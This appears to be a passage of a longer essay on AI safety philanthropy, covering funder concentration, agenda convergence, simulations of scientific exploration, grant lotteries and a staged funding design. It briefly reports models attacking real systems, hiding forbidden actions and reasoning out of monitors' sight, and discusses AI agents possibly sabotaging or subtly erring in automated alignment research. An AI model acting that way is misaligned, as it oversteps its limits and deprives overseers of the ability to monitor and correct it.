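A grant for dissenting AI architectures adds most where few others fund the same work. Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures.

### The funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts it on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

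The table gives estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in the summer of 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
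| Smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million |

Longview advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to about 56%. Across the whole list, the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 2.6 in 2026. This number equals 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. Philanthropy is therefore becoming less concentrated but still has the equivalent of fewer than three equal-sized funders.

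The estimates are rough. Longview's figure for 2026 is twice what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The foundation's work on AI risks includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is $49 million higher than the organisation's own.

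Even the size of the field is uncertain. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety that year. The bulletin's entries for 2025 total only about $550 million, even though Coefficient Giving more than doubled its spending in 2025, so the two sources must be counting different things. The bulletin also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

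The largest unknown is how much Anthropic's shareholders will give now that the company is public. The bulletin has no entry for them because it predates the November listing. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a large increase in donations but says the amount and timing are unclear. New donors would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, but people who became rich from language models may also expect them to prevail over other architectures. In that case, the number of funders would grow faster than the range of approaches they fund.

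Several funders can also back the same organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's backers. This makes the group less vulnerable if one funder withdraws, but it does not help a researcher whom all three have turned down.

### What they pay for

A dominant funder can still pay for minority research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit that aims to find, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, theoretical reasons to expect it to be safe. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), leads Resolution. It plans to pursue several lines of research at once, any of which could fail. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that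 a person can judge claims too difficult to check directly. Another is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs, and the grant decision took six weeks. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. An unpopular agenda therefore has more money than ever before, but its funding depends on one organisation's continued approval.

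The British government tried spreading smaller grants more widely through the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with government, company and charitable partners. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at up to £1 million each. The funded projects included LawZero's Scientist AI, economists' research on how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists' work on a more predictable way to train them.

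UK AISI promised another funding round for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year. Researchers from the AISI team that ran the project have helped to found Resolution. The first round shows that hundreds of people outside the usual organisations will propose alignment research when asked, but not how many of the rejected proposals were good.

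The best recent map of technical research is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025. It sorts papers and blog posts into agendas, 74 of which have at least one listed output. Adding up the entries by type gives these totals:

| Kind of research | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, controlling and studying models from the outside | 222 | 29% |
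| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Many-agent systems and whose values AI should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs intended to be safe by construction | 13 | 2% |

The last row consists of guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI. In the earlier example of a 100-unit budget, a funder would choose a split this lopsided only if it were about 96% sure the favourite would win.

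But counting papers understates the minority's resources, since LawZero has commitments of up to C$300 million and only two outputs on the list. Some of the theory would also apply to any architecture. The field's methods vary much more than the systems it studies. The work in the first three rows, almost four-fifths of the outputs, uses many different methods but mostly concerns language models.

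Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review and admits that the review mostly captures work that is ready to publish. It may therefore miss the early, hard-to-explain research that a funder of dissent would most like to find. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches, also reported that the titles listed for its work were invented, although the links were correct. Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, paid for the review.

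The companion website to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts agendas by the problem they might solve. It lists 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A funder could use these counts to look for gaps, though a few well-staffed agendas may be more valuable than many tiny ones.

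### Why agendas converge

When one funder has most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to recognise that more capable models had made technical safety research more productive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller group of donors, was already paying for some of that research. This illustrates why a second funder with different judgement is useful.

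Coefficient Giving also says it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety, partly because Good Ventures declines some promising projects. That estimate comes from an organisation trying to attract donors, but if it is roughly right, good work is going unfunded partly because of one foundation's preferences.

Gaps in AI safety work can come from a lack of founders as well as a lack of money. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an appeal from Coefficient Giving, says that perhaps most useful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because few promising people apply. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff closed an open call for proposals so they could spend more time looking for founders. Headhunting can fill the gaps that grantmakers already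 see, but it is less likely to find an idea they have never considered. Coefficient Giving still accepts general applications, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This may help unusual proposals that a committee would reject.

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Resolution's founders say that safety research at these companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Researchers may join intending to try something else, but urgent problems with the next model take up their time. The founders compete with these companies for researchers, so they have an interest in this account, but one of them, Irving, has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

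Independent groups can also become part of a large company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or partnership. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI and joined Goodfire. Such a deal could give an unusual agenda more computing power, but its researchers would then depend on the large company's priorities.

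Access to the best models also favours large organisations. Resolution expects companies to withhold some of their most capable systems from outsiders who lack strong security. A large non-profit can spread the cost of that security over many projects, whereas a three-person group may have to work with older models. Funders also find it easier to make one large grant than 20 small ones. Resolution tries to keep the advantages of small groups by letting its research directors choose their own topics and staff, but they all report to Irving.

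Experienced researchers are scarce, and Resolution acknowledges that it may take them from other new organisations. It does not plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. Those people often start in programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving supports MATS and BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people.

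A newcomer who learns from a mentor will probably start on the mentor's kind of problem, and the companies that hire alumni need people for the same kinds of problem. This is a plausible cause of convergence, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how many alumni later chose a different agenda. Without these programmes, there might be fewer safety researchers of every kind.

### How Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

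Researchers also converge because they respond to the same events. For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

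Lindsey gives several reasons. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Monitors may therefore have to inspect a model's internal activity instead of reading its words. The original goal had also proved difficult. Newer tools that translate internal activity into text were already useful in Anthropic's monitoring, though not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

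These are good reasons for a team inside an AI company to change course. It has access to the misbehaving models, and few others can do the same work. But Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so two of the best-equipped groups have now moved away from trying to understand networks fully. An outside funder who still values that goal has a stronger case for supporting it than in 2025. The case is weaker in another respect, because two expert teams tried the approach and decided their time was better spent elsewhere. DeepMind had urged others to follow it, so a funder should not treat the two decisions as independent evidence.

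Although Lindsey's team has narrowed some of its work, it is also starting research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of detail, and it still studies basic questions such as how training affects behaviour in new situations. A funder would need to find out which questions the team has stopped studying before paying someone else to answer them.

### Will AI researchers widen the search?

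AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. They could make neglected ideas easier to test, or give every researcher the same advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated the effects on a community of 100 scientists.

Each scientist's research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain statistical method. How well one decision works depends on nine others, so a scientist who improves a strategy one step at a time can get stuck with one that no single change improves, even though better strategies exist. In each round, a scientist may copy the most successful colleague they know, experiment with a decision they understand, or ask an AI system. The AI can advise on only ten of the 20 decisions. In the basic version, it tells everyone to copy those ten from the most successful scientist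 in the community.

The AI's uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by an average of 25%. The effect on the final result depended on how separable the problem was. When at least 80% of the links between decisions fell within either the AI's half of the problem or the other half, moderate use of the AI improved the result. When 70% or fewer did, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use made the community less successful than one without AI.

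The AI did harm by leading scientists to settle too early on strategies that looked good at the time and to waste rounds on advice that did not suit the rest of their strategy. More capable communities had more to lose, and when each scientist could experiment with 15 of the decisions, AI advice produced quick gains that often turned into losses by the end.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. Copying a random member of the top tenth, instead of always copying the leader, helped only when the problem was easy to separate into parts. Advice tailored to each scientist's whole strategy helped in a much wider range of cases and, when scientists used it sparingly, preserved or slightly increased variety. It worked better when scientists spent their own time on decisions the AI could not advise on. The tailored AI always had perfect information about each scientist's best next change,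 far more than a real system has, but a version that sometimes gave bad advice did only slightly worse.

Alignment research looks more like the difficult cases, because the value of an experiment often depends on hard-to-check assumptions about what it measures. If so, safety researchers who all ask the same few models for their next idea may lose more from reduced variety than they gain from the models' help. The simulation cannot show how large that loss would be, because its scientists and AI can only change their answers to the same 20 questions, not come up with new ones.

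In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. They worry that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, they may make the same mistakes because they share weights, data and training methods.

Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 50% chance of missing a hidden danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every paper misses the danger when it is false, the chance is at least one in ten. A developer who treated the papers as independent evidence would underestimate the chance that all ten missed the danger by a factor of at least 100.

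Human researchers also share assumptions, and whole fields have been wrong together, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors made by AI agents doing research will be harder to spot. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents can also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may not get another chance.

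Choosing which directions to fund is one of the tasks they expect people to have trouble supervising, so a funder can't rely on an AI system to judge whether the field is diverse enough. The funder could require projects to check their results with models from different companies, as Resolution plans to do with models from different families. That should catch some errors, but not those caused by the similar data and methods the companies use.

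Irving co-wrote the paper and now leads Resolution, an organisation that depends on automated research. Resolution accepts that automation may not work in time, but it hopes that theory will help, because a proof can be checked without relying on a reviewer's impression. Automated research is therefore most likely to widen the search where results are easy to check, as in mathematics, and to narrow it where people have to rely on the models' judgement.

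### If powerful AI comes within a few years

Short timelines are the strongest argument for concentrating money. Coefficient Giving thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and Resolution thinks the same of superintelligence. The rapid doubling of METR's time horizons makes this easier to believe. If they are right, developers will probably build the first such systems with today's methods, because a new architecture would need years of engineering to catch up. Safety research on that architecture would address the wrong system, and an eight-year theoretical programme would still be unfinished. Both would also take experienced researchers away from studying models that already misbehave.

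This argument is strong against slow work on unlikely architectures. It is much weaker against quick tests of unpopular methods on language models, because those tests can finish in time and use the relevant systems. Resolution accepts the short timeline and still wants to make many different bets.

Nobody knows the timeline, however. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across a range of dates. Short timelines reduce the value of slow research without eliminating it. If a funder sees a 30% chance that dangerous AI is more than eight years away, an eight-year programme has a 30% chance of finishing in time. If a two-year project has a 65% chance, the longer programme needs to be a little more than twice as valuable, if completed in time, to be the better choice.

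A funder can also mistakenly discount slow research twice. Today's methods are most likely to lose their lead if AI takes a long time to arrive, which is also when slow research can finish. Suppose there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI takes more than eight years to arrive, and that a rival architecture has a 30% chance of winning if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. An eight-year programme on the rival would finish in time only in the slower case, so its chance of being both finished and relevant is 30% of 30%, or 9%. A funder who instead multiplies the rival's overall chance of winning, 12.5%, by the 30% chance of finishing in time gets less than 4%, because the 12.5% already accounts for how likely the slower case is.

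AI labour could shorten the eight-year programme. If agents can do three-quarters of the work ten times as fast, and the rest still takes people as long as before, the programme would take 2.6 years. If agents can do only a quarter of the work that fast, it would take 6.2 years. A dissenting agenda of proofs and well-defined experiments therefore benefits far more than one that mainly needs new concepts. But agents also speed up mainstream safety research and the development of dangerous systems, so a funder should compare how much each project gains from them rather than assume that AI makes every long shot affordable.

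The best reason to keep some variety even on a short timeline is that similar safety methods can fail together. Suppose a developer uses two methods, either of which is enough to prevent a disaster, and each has a probability *p* of failing. If *r* is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two methods each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1% when the failures are independent, 5.5% when their correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together, in which case the second method adds nothing. A second method that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, would cut the chance of disaster to 3%. That makes it a better addition than one that fails 10% of the time but has a correlation of 0.5 with the first.

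If models stop putting their important thoughts into words, as Lindsey warns they might, every method that relies on reading those words will become less useful at once. Funding three more such methods would offer little protection, but a method that inspects internal activity might still work. Funders can get this kind of variety without a new architecture. An unpopular method may still fail for the same reasons as mainstream ones, so applicants should explain what could make the mainstream methods fail and why theirs would still work.

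## Ways of funding dissent and how they have performed

Most research funders choose projects by asking experts to review proposals. If most of the experts favour one approach, unpopular projects tend to lose, even when the funder would like to support some of them. Funders have tried remedies such as long grants with few conditions and lotteries among good proposals. Philosophers have compared some of these methods in simulations, and economists and evaluators have studied a few real programmes.

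### Exploring a landscape

In the bandit models, scientists chose between only two methods, but a funder may receive hundreds of proposals, many of them similar. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents this situation as a map. Each point on the map is an approach to a research topic, meaning a combination of a question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Neighbouring approaches differ only slightly. The height of the ground shows how significant an approach's results would be.

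The simulation's map was mostly flat, with two hills. Scientists started on the flat ground and learned about approaches by trying them or by observing others. Some ignored their colleagues' work, "followers" preferred approaches that others had tried, and "mavericks" avoided those approaches. All-maverick groups did far better than the rest, and adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive too.

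*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) weakened this case for funding dissent by reporting mistakes in the code for the two kinds of scientist that the mavericks had beaten. Those who ignored their colleagues were supposed to keep walking across flat ground, but in the program they stood still 98% of the time. Groups of ten of these scientists took an average of 6,075 steps to find both hills, while ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, needed 249.

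Weisberg and Muldoon also measured progress by the share of significant approaches that somebody had tried, which favours mavericks because they always look for untried ones. The philosopher Samuli Pöyhönen instead measured how significant each group's current work was, and made scientists wait ten steps whenever they entered a new approach. An equal mixture of mavericks and followers then reached highly significant approaches sooner than mavericks alone. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, likewise attributed the result that mavericks do best alone to implausible modelling choices, and found that a mixture can be better.

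Pöyhönen then built a model in which 50 scientists could either improve their own approach step by step or move towards a more successful colleague's. Working on an approach gradually used up its value. When similar approaches had similar value, mixing loners with scientists who readily copied others made little difference, because both kinds found the valuable approaches.

Diversity helped when Pöyhönen added many small bumps, which represent dead ends, to the model. Loners got stuck on the bumps. Scientists who copied one another reached a hill together, but once they had exhausted it, none of them knew where the other hill was. Replacing ten of the 50 copiers with loners raised the group's output, because at least one loner was usually still working on the neglected hill and the copiers could follow.

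The bandit models did not show how large a minority a field needs. In Pöyhönen's model, the best share of loners was between 10% and 20%, and a larger share reduced output. That range applies to one artificial map. When the hills were quick to exhaust, groups made up entirely of loners could do better than groups of copiers. In *Better than best*, a later simulation, groups could do better when members copied any colleague with a better solution than when they always copied the best one.

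### Adding a funder to the map

Scientists in these models choose their own work, but real scientists often need a grant first. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder. Each simulated year, scientists whose grants have ended compete with newcomers for funding, and about one applicant in five succeeds. Grants last two to seven years, and the simulation runs for 50. Finishing a project uses up its value. In the fuller version of the model, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and a group of projects elsewhere on the map more valuable.

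Avin compared four ways of choosing:

- **Peer review** funds the most promising proposals among those close to earlier work. Reviewers cannot judge a project more than two steps from anything already tried.
- **A lottery** picks applicants at random.
- **Triage** gives half the grants by peer review and draws lots for the other half among proposals too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge.
- **"Old boys"** keeps funding the original scientists and admits nobody new.

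An imaginary funder who knew the true value of every project served as a benchmark.

The choice of method mattered on grids of at least 100 by 100 (10,000 possible projects), where the lottery did much better than peer review. In the fuller version of the model, the lottery and triage did about as well as the all-knowing funder, probably because knowing today's best project is less useful when each discovery changes the ranking.

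The lottery's advantage over peer review shrank when reviewers could see further. Triage, which mixes the two, outperformed peer review even when reviewers could see four or five steps, so it is the safer choice for a funder that does not know how good its reviewers are.

Avin's model assumes that all scientists are equally able and complete every project, so its lottery never funds an incompetent team. Avin also warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model. If the result applies to AI safety, it supports using a lottery in an open call for new ideas. A call for tests of one monitoring method would attract a much narrower range of proposals, so the funder would have less to gain from a lottery.

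### Why reviewers and applicants avoid risk

Avin based the reviewers' short sight on an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), who randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals and collected 2,130 scores. An independent expert listed each proposal's key terms, and Boudreau's team checked how many were new to the literature. According to Avin, proposals scored best when about half their terms were new, and scores fell steeply once more than 70% were.

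The low scores may have been justified if very novel projects fail more often. *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015) cites an experiment that tested reviewers more fairly. They read invented medical studies with equally strong evidence and gave higher ratings to those that supported conventional treatments.

Stanford argues that three changes have made science more conservative. Until the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists were wealthy amateurs who could ignore their colleagues' opinions. The professionals who followed needed their colleagues' approval to keep their jobs, but could still choose how to pursue their research. After the Second World War, they increasingly had to persuade a panel before starting a project. Large laboratories then made younger researchers dependent on the grants of a senior scientist, who now has a whole team's careers to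 protect.

The rising age of grant holders fits this account. Researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. Longer training and an ageing workforce could explain part of the change. AI safety is a younger field, but its new researchers also depend on a few funders and senior mentors.

In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom offer an explanation for researchers' caution that does not depend on biased reviewers. The scientific community sees what researchers publish but not how hard they work, so it cannot tell whether someone whose project failed took a worthwhile risk or did very little. To keep people working, it has to reward publications more than failures, which also encourages them to choose safe projects.

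In their numerical example, a researcher chooses the project's risk, r, which is the chance that it produces nothing publishable despite full effort. If it does produce something, the result is worth r on average. With effort e between 0 and 1, the expected output is

e × r(1 − r)

Output is highest, at 0.25, when researchers work at full effort and take a risk of one half. Under the reward system that suits researchers best, they take less risk and work less hard, and output falls to about 0.203. Much larger prizes for major discoveries would restore output, but researchers would be worse off because so many would end up with little.

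If a scientific community could see how hard researchers worked, it could pay everyone who did the work the same amount, whatever the result, and researchers would take the most productive level of risk. A funder with 20 grantees can get closer to this than a whole community can, because it can read their code, inspect their records and talk to them every month. But its grantees will still need other jobs later, and those employers will see only their publications.

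Gross and Bergstrom point out that funders send a mixed message when they ask for risky research and then judge applicants by their past output. According to Stanford, the US National Science Foundation has mostly tried to encourage risk by telling reviewers to support it and to comment on how transformative each proposal might be, which leaves the decision with the same people.

### Wu and O'Connor's advice to funders

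Wu and O'Connor, who advised against encouraging stubbornness, think funders are well placed to create variety. A field could keep exploring if a few laboratories always worked on less promising approaches. Nobody can order academics to do this, but funders can give most of their money to the leading approach and reserve smaller sums for others. The reserve should be larger when getting the right answer matters more than a quick one.

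Wu and O'Connor want funders in the same field to coordinate, so that if one spends everything on a single topic, the others fund different ones. Somebody also has to keep track of the results, because news of unpopular work may not spread.

One recommendation is to give long grants to laboratories that cannot easily change direction because they depend on special equipment or training. Shorter grants can be enough where switching is easy, as in computer simulation and many safety experiments on small models. A team that has spent years building a world model cannot switch as easily.

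When experts disagree about which approach is promising, Wu and O'Connor suggest a weighted lottery that favors the preferred approaches but gives the others some chance. They also think it may be fair to compensate researchers who take on unpopular work, since those researchers are less likely to make a discovery and earn credit for it.

Variety can also last too long, as it did in the simulated groups that split permanently into camps. Wu and O'Connor say that in a field divided like this, a funder may need to cut money for fringe research or pay for meetings that help people reach agreement.

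Companies can also exploit variety in research methods without corrupting anyone. Wu and O'Connor cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner on how a company can fund only the scientists whose methods already tend to favour its product. An AI company could likewise support the safety researchers whose tests its models usually pass. A charity that funds several kinds of test should therefore check who else is paying for each one. Wu and O'Connor would also require companies to share research results, which would help public funders see where the gaps are.

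### Long grants

Their advice comes mostly from models. The best-known evidence from real grants on giving researchers more time and freedom is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity. The institute appointed researchers for five years, usually renewed them at least once and let them change direction. Those it dropped got two years to wind down. Under its standard grants, the NIH funded specific projects for shorter periods and was less forgiving of failure.

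After their appointment, the institute's researchers published 39% more papers than similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. One would expect more highly cited papers and more poorly cited ones from researchers taking bigger risks.

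The institute did not choose its researchers at random, although Azoulay and his colleagues adjusted for differences in their earlier careers. It also gave them prestige and generous funding, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from the length of the grants. The researchers were also some of the best biologists in the United States, so the results give a funder good reason to offer five years of freedom to someone with an excellent record, as CIFAR did for Hinton's group, but are much weaker evidence of what an unknown dissenter would do with it.

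### Lotteries in practice

Lotteries make grants easier to study, because applicants who win and lose a fair draw differ only by chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council began a grant lottery in 2013. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) compares it with two later schemes, one in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation. All three were intended to encourage novel ideas.

A New Zealand research council had reviewers make a shortlist, then funded applicants from it at random. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. According to HERC, the Oxford health economics centre involved in the study, the results were inconclusive on whether a grant affected later output.

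The grants may still have had an effect. If the 88 researchers had split evenly into winners and losers, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is large. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the same reliability would take nearly 800 people.

Since 2022, the British Academy has used a lottery to award its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Assessors decide which applications are good enough, and a draw picks the winners from those. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants* gives saving assessors' time as one reason for the lottery. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities have applied and won since the change, and that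 rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily. These findings don't show whether the funded research is better or more original.

The newest evidence comes from Austria, where the national science fund, FWF, runs a programme called 1000 Ideas for research too risky for its ordinary grants. Grants are €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. The fund's scientific board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury decides which are good enough, and the final choice is partly random. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results of an evaluation the FWF commissioned.

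Under the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less for winning a grant, and signs of novelty in their earlier publications mattered more. A fair draw cannot favour novelty, so the jury probably let more unusual proposals into the pool when it did not have to rank them. Winners later combined fields in new ways more often than unfunded applicants did. Citations to their papers also varied more than citations to papers from the FWF's ordinary grants. This wider spread does not show that the programme succeeded, because choosing badly would produce it just as taking good risks should.

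About a fifth of the grant holders said that their original approach had failed. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, puts the figure at about a quarter. Most grant holders had no trouble publishing, even when their hypothesis was wrong, because they could report a new method or an unexpected finding. This suggests that a failed risky project doesn't have to ruin a researcher's career, at least when the grant is short.

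The programme had cost €16.3 million, and its researchers had raised €47.5 million in further funding. The evaluators treat this as evidence that small grants attract larger ones. But some of these researchers would have raised money anyway. The fairest comparison would be with applicants who reached the draw and lost. The evaluators recommend keeping 1000 Ideas separate from the ordinary grants because larger budgets would make reviewers cautious again. The FWF says planned improvements will depend on its budget for 2027–2029.

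### A design for an AI safety funder

Suppose a foundation has $40 million to spend on technical AI safety over four years. It could reserve 15%, or $6 million, for unpopular approaches, split equally among three stages.

| Stage | Number of grants | Size of each | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 20 | $100,000 | 6 months |
| Fuller test | 5 | $400,000 | 18 months |
| Small research group | 2 | $1 million | 2 years |

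The 15% share is a judgement. It falls within the range that worked best in Pöyhönen's model, and in the earlier example of a 100-unit budget it suits a funder about 91% sure of the leading approach. Avin's triage gave half its grants to unfamiliar work, so the models do not agree on a number. Fixing the share in advance is also a judgement, but otherwise staff could always find an urgent mainstream project to fund instead.

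To choose the first 20 proposals, reviewers first reject any that are incompetent or dangerous, such as a plan to build a powerful system on an untested architecture. If 60 remain, the reviewers name the 20 they like best. The foundation then randomly draws ten winners from these and ten from the other 40, which gives the favourites a 50% chance and the others 25%. Avin's simulation and the Austrian results support choosing partly at random, but nobody has measured which odds work best.

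**Registering forecasts.** Before the draw, each team describes a test, says which result would count against its approach and gives the probability that it will succeed. A researcher who favours the mainstream approach forecasts the same test. For example, a team might give itself a 60% chance of finding at least eight of ten faults that other people have hidden in a small world model, while the sceptic gives it 15%. The foundation can score each forecast with

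(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a lower score is better. If the team succeeds, it scores 0.16 and the sceptic 0.72. If it fails, it scores 0.36 and the sceptic 0.02. If both had said 90%, the test would tell the foundation little about their disagreement, and the team should propose a harder one.

This follows the Lakatosian checklist's advice to record predictions before the results come in, but none of the grant programmes described here has tested it. A single score could be luck, but with three forecasts from each of 20 teams, the foundation could begin to see whether the dissenters or the sceptics judge these projects better.

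The Austrian programme shows that small first grants can work, but the case for paying in stages depends on how well the foundation can recognise a good project partway through. Suppose one proposal in ten deserves full support, which costs $1.5 million over the three stages. If the foundation spent its $6 million on four full grants chosen at random, it would support an average of 0.4 good projects to the end.

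If the foundation starts 20 projects instead, two of them should be good. If each review passes 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones, about five projects will reach the second stage and about two will reach the third. On average, 1.3 of the projects that reach the third stage will be good, three times as many as with full grants. If the reviews are no better than chance, the average falls to 0.2, because half the money goes to projects that the foundation later drops. The two methods produce the same number of good projects when a good project has about a 45% chance of passing each review.

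Staged funding therefore suits approaches with quick, informative tests, but not a theory that needs eight years to produce anything or a system that needs $5 million of equipment before its first experiment. In those cases, the foundation should either make one long commitment, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did, or decline to fund the work.

**Rewarding honest failure.** Within each stage, the foundation pays for the work even if a test fails. Gross and Bergstrom's model supports this, as long as staff can see that the team did the work. Results still have to decide who moves to the next stage, so some career risk remains. The foundation could reduce that risk by setting aside three months' pay in every grant for people whose projects end, and by letting them apply again with a different idea. Three months is a guess at what would reassure applicants.

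**Stopping.** The grant agreement says that a project ends if any of these things happens:

1. The team does not run its registered test, or refuses to publish the result.
2. The test gives the result that the team said would count against its approach, and the team cannot suggest a change that leads to a new prediction.
3. Two tests in a row are inconclusive.

A team can ask once for six more months. The bandit simulations support allowing this second attempt, because groups did better when scientists did not abandon a method at the first disappointing result. The exact limits are arbitrary, as Feyerabend would have pointed out, but the team knows them from the start. A project that passes all three stages leaves the programme and competes for the foundation's other $34 million, so it does not keep a protected place forever.

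To check whether the programme works, the foundation should follow both the 20 applicants who win the draw and the 40 who lose, and compare winners and losers who had the same odds. With one round, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations. Three rounds, or three foundations using the same rules, would lower that threshold to a little under 0.5, though the foundations would also need to agree on what to measure. Citations are easy to count, but a safety funder would learn more by asking independent researchers, several years later, which results had changed how anyone tests or trains an AI system.
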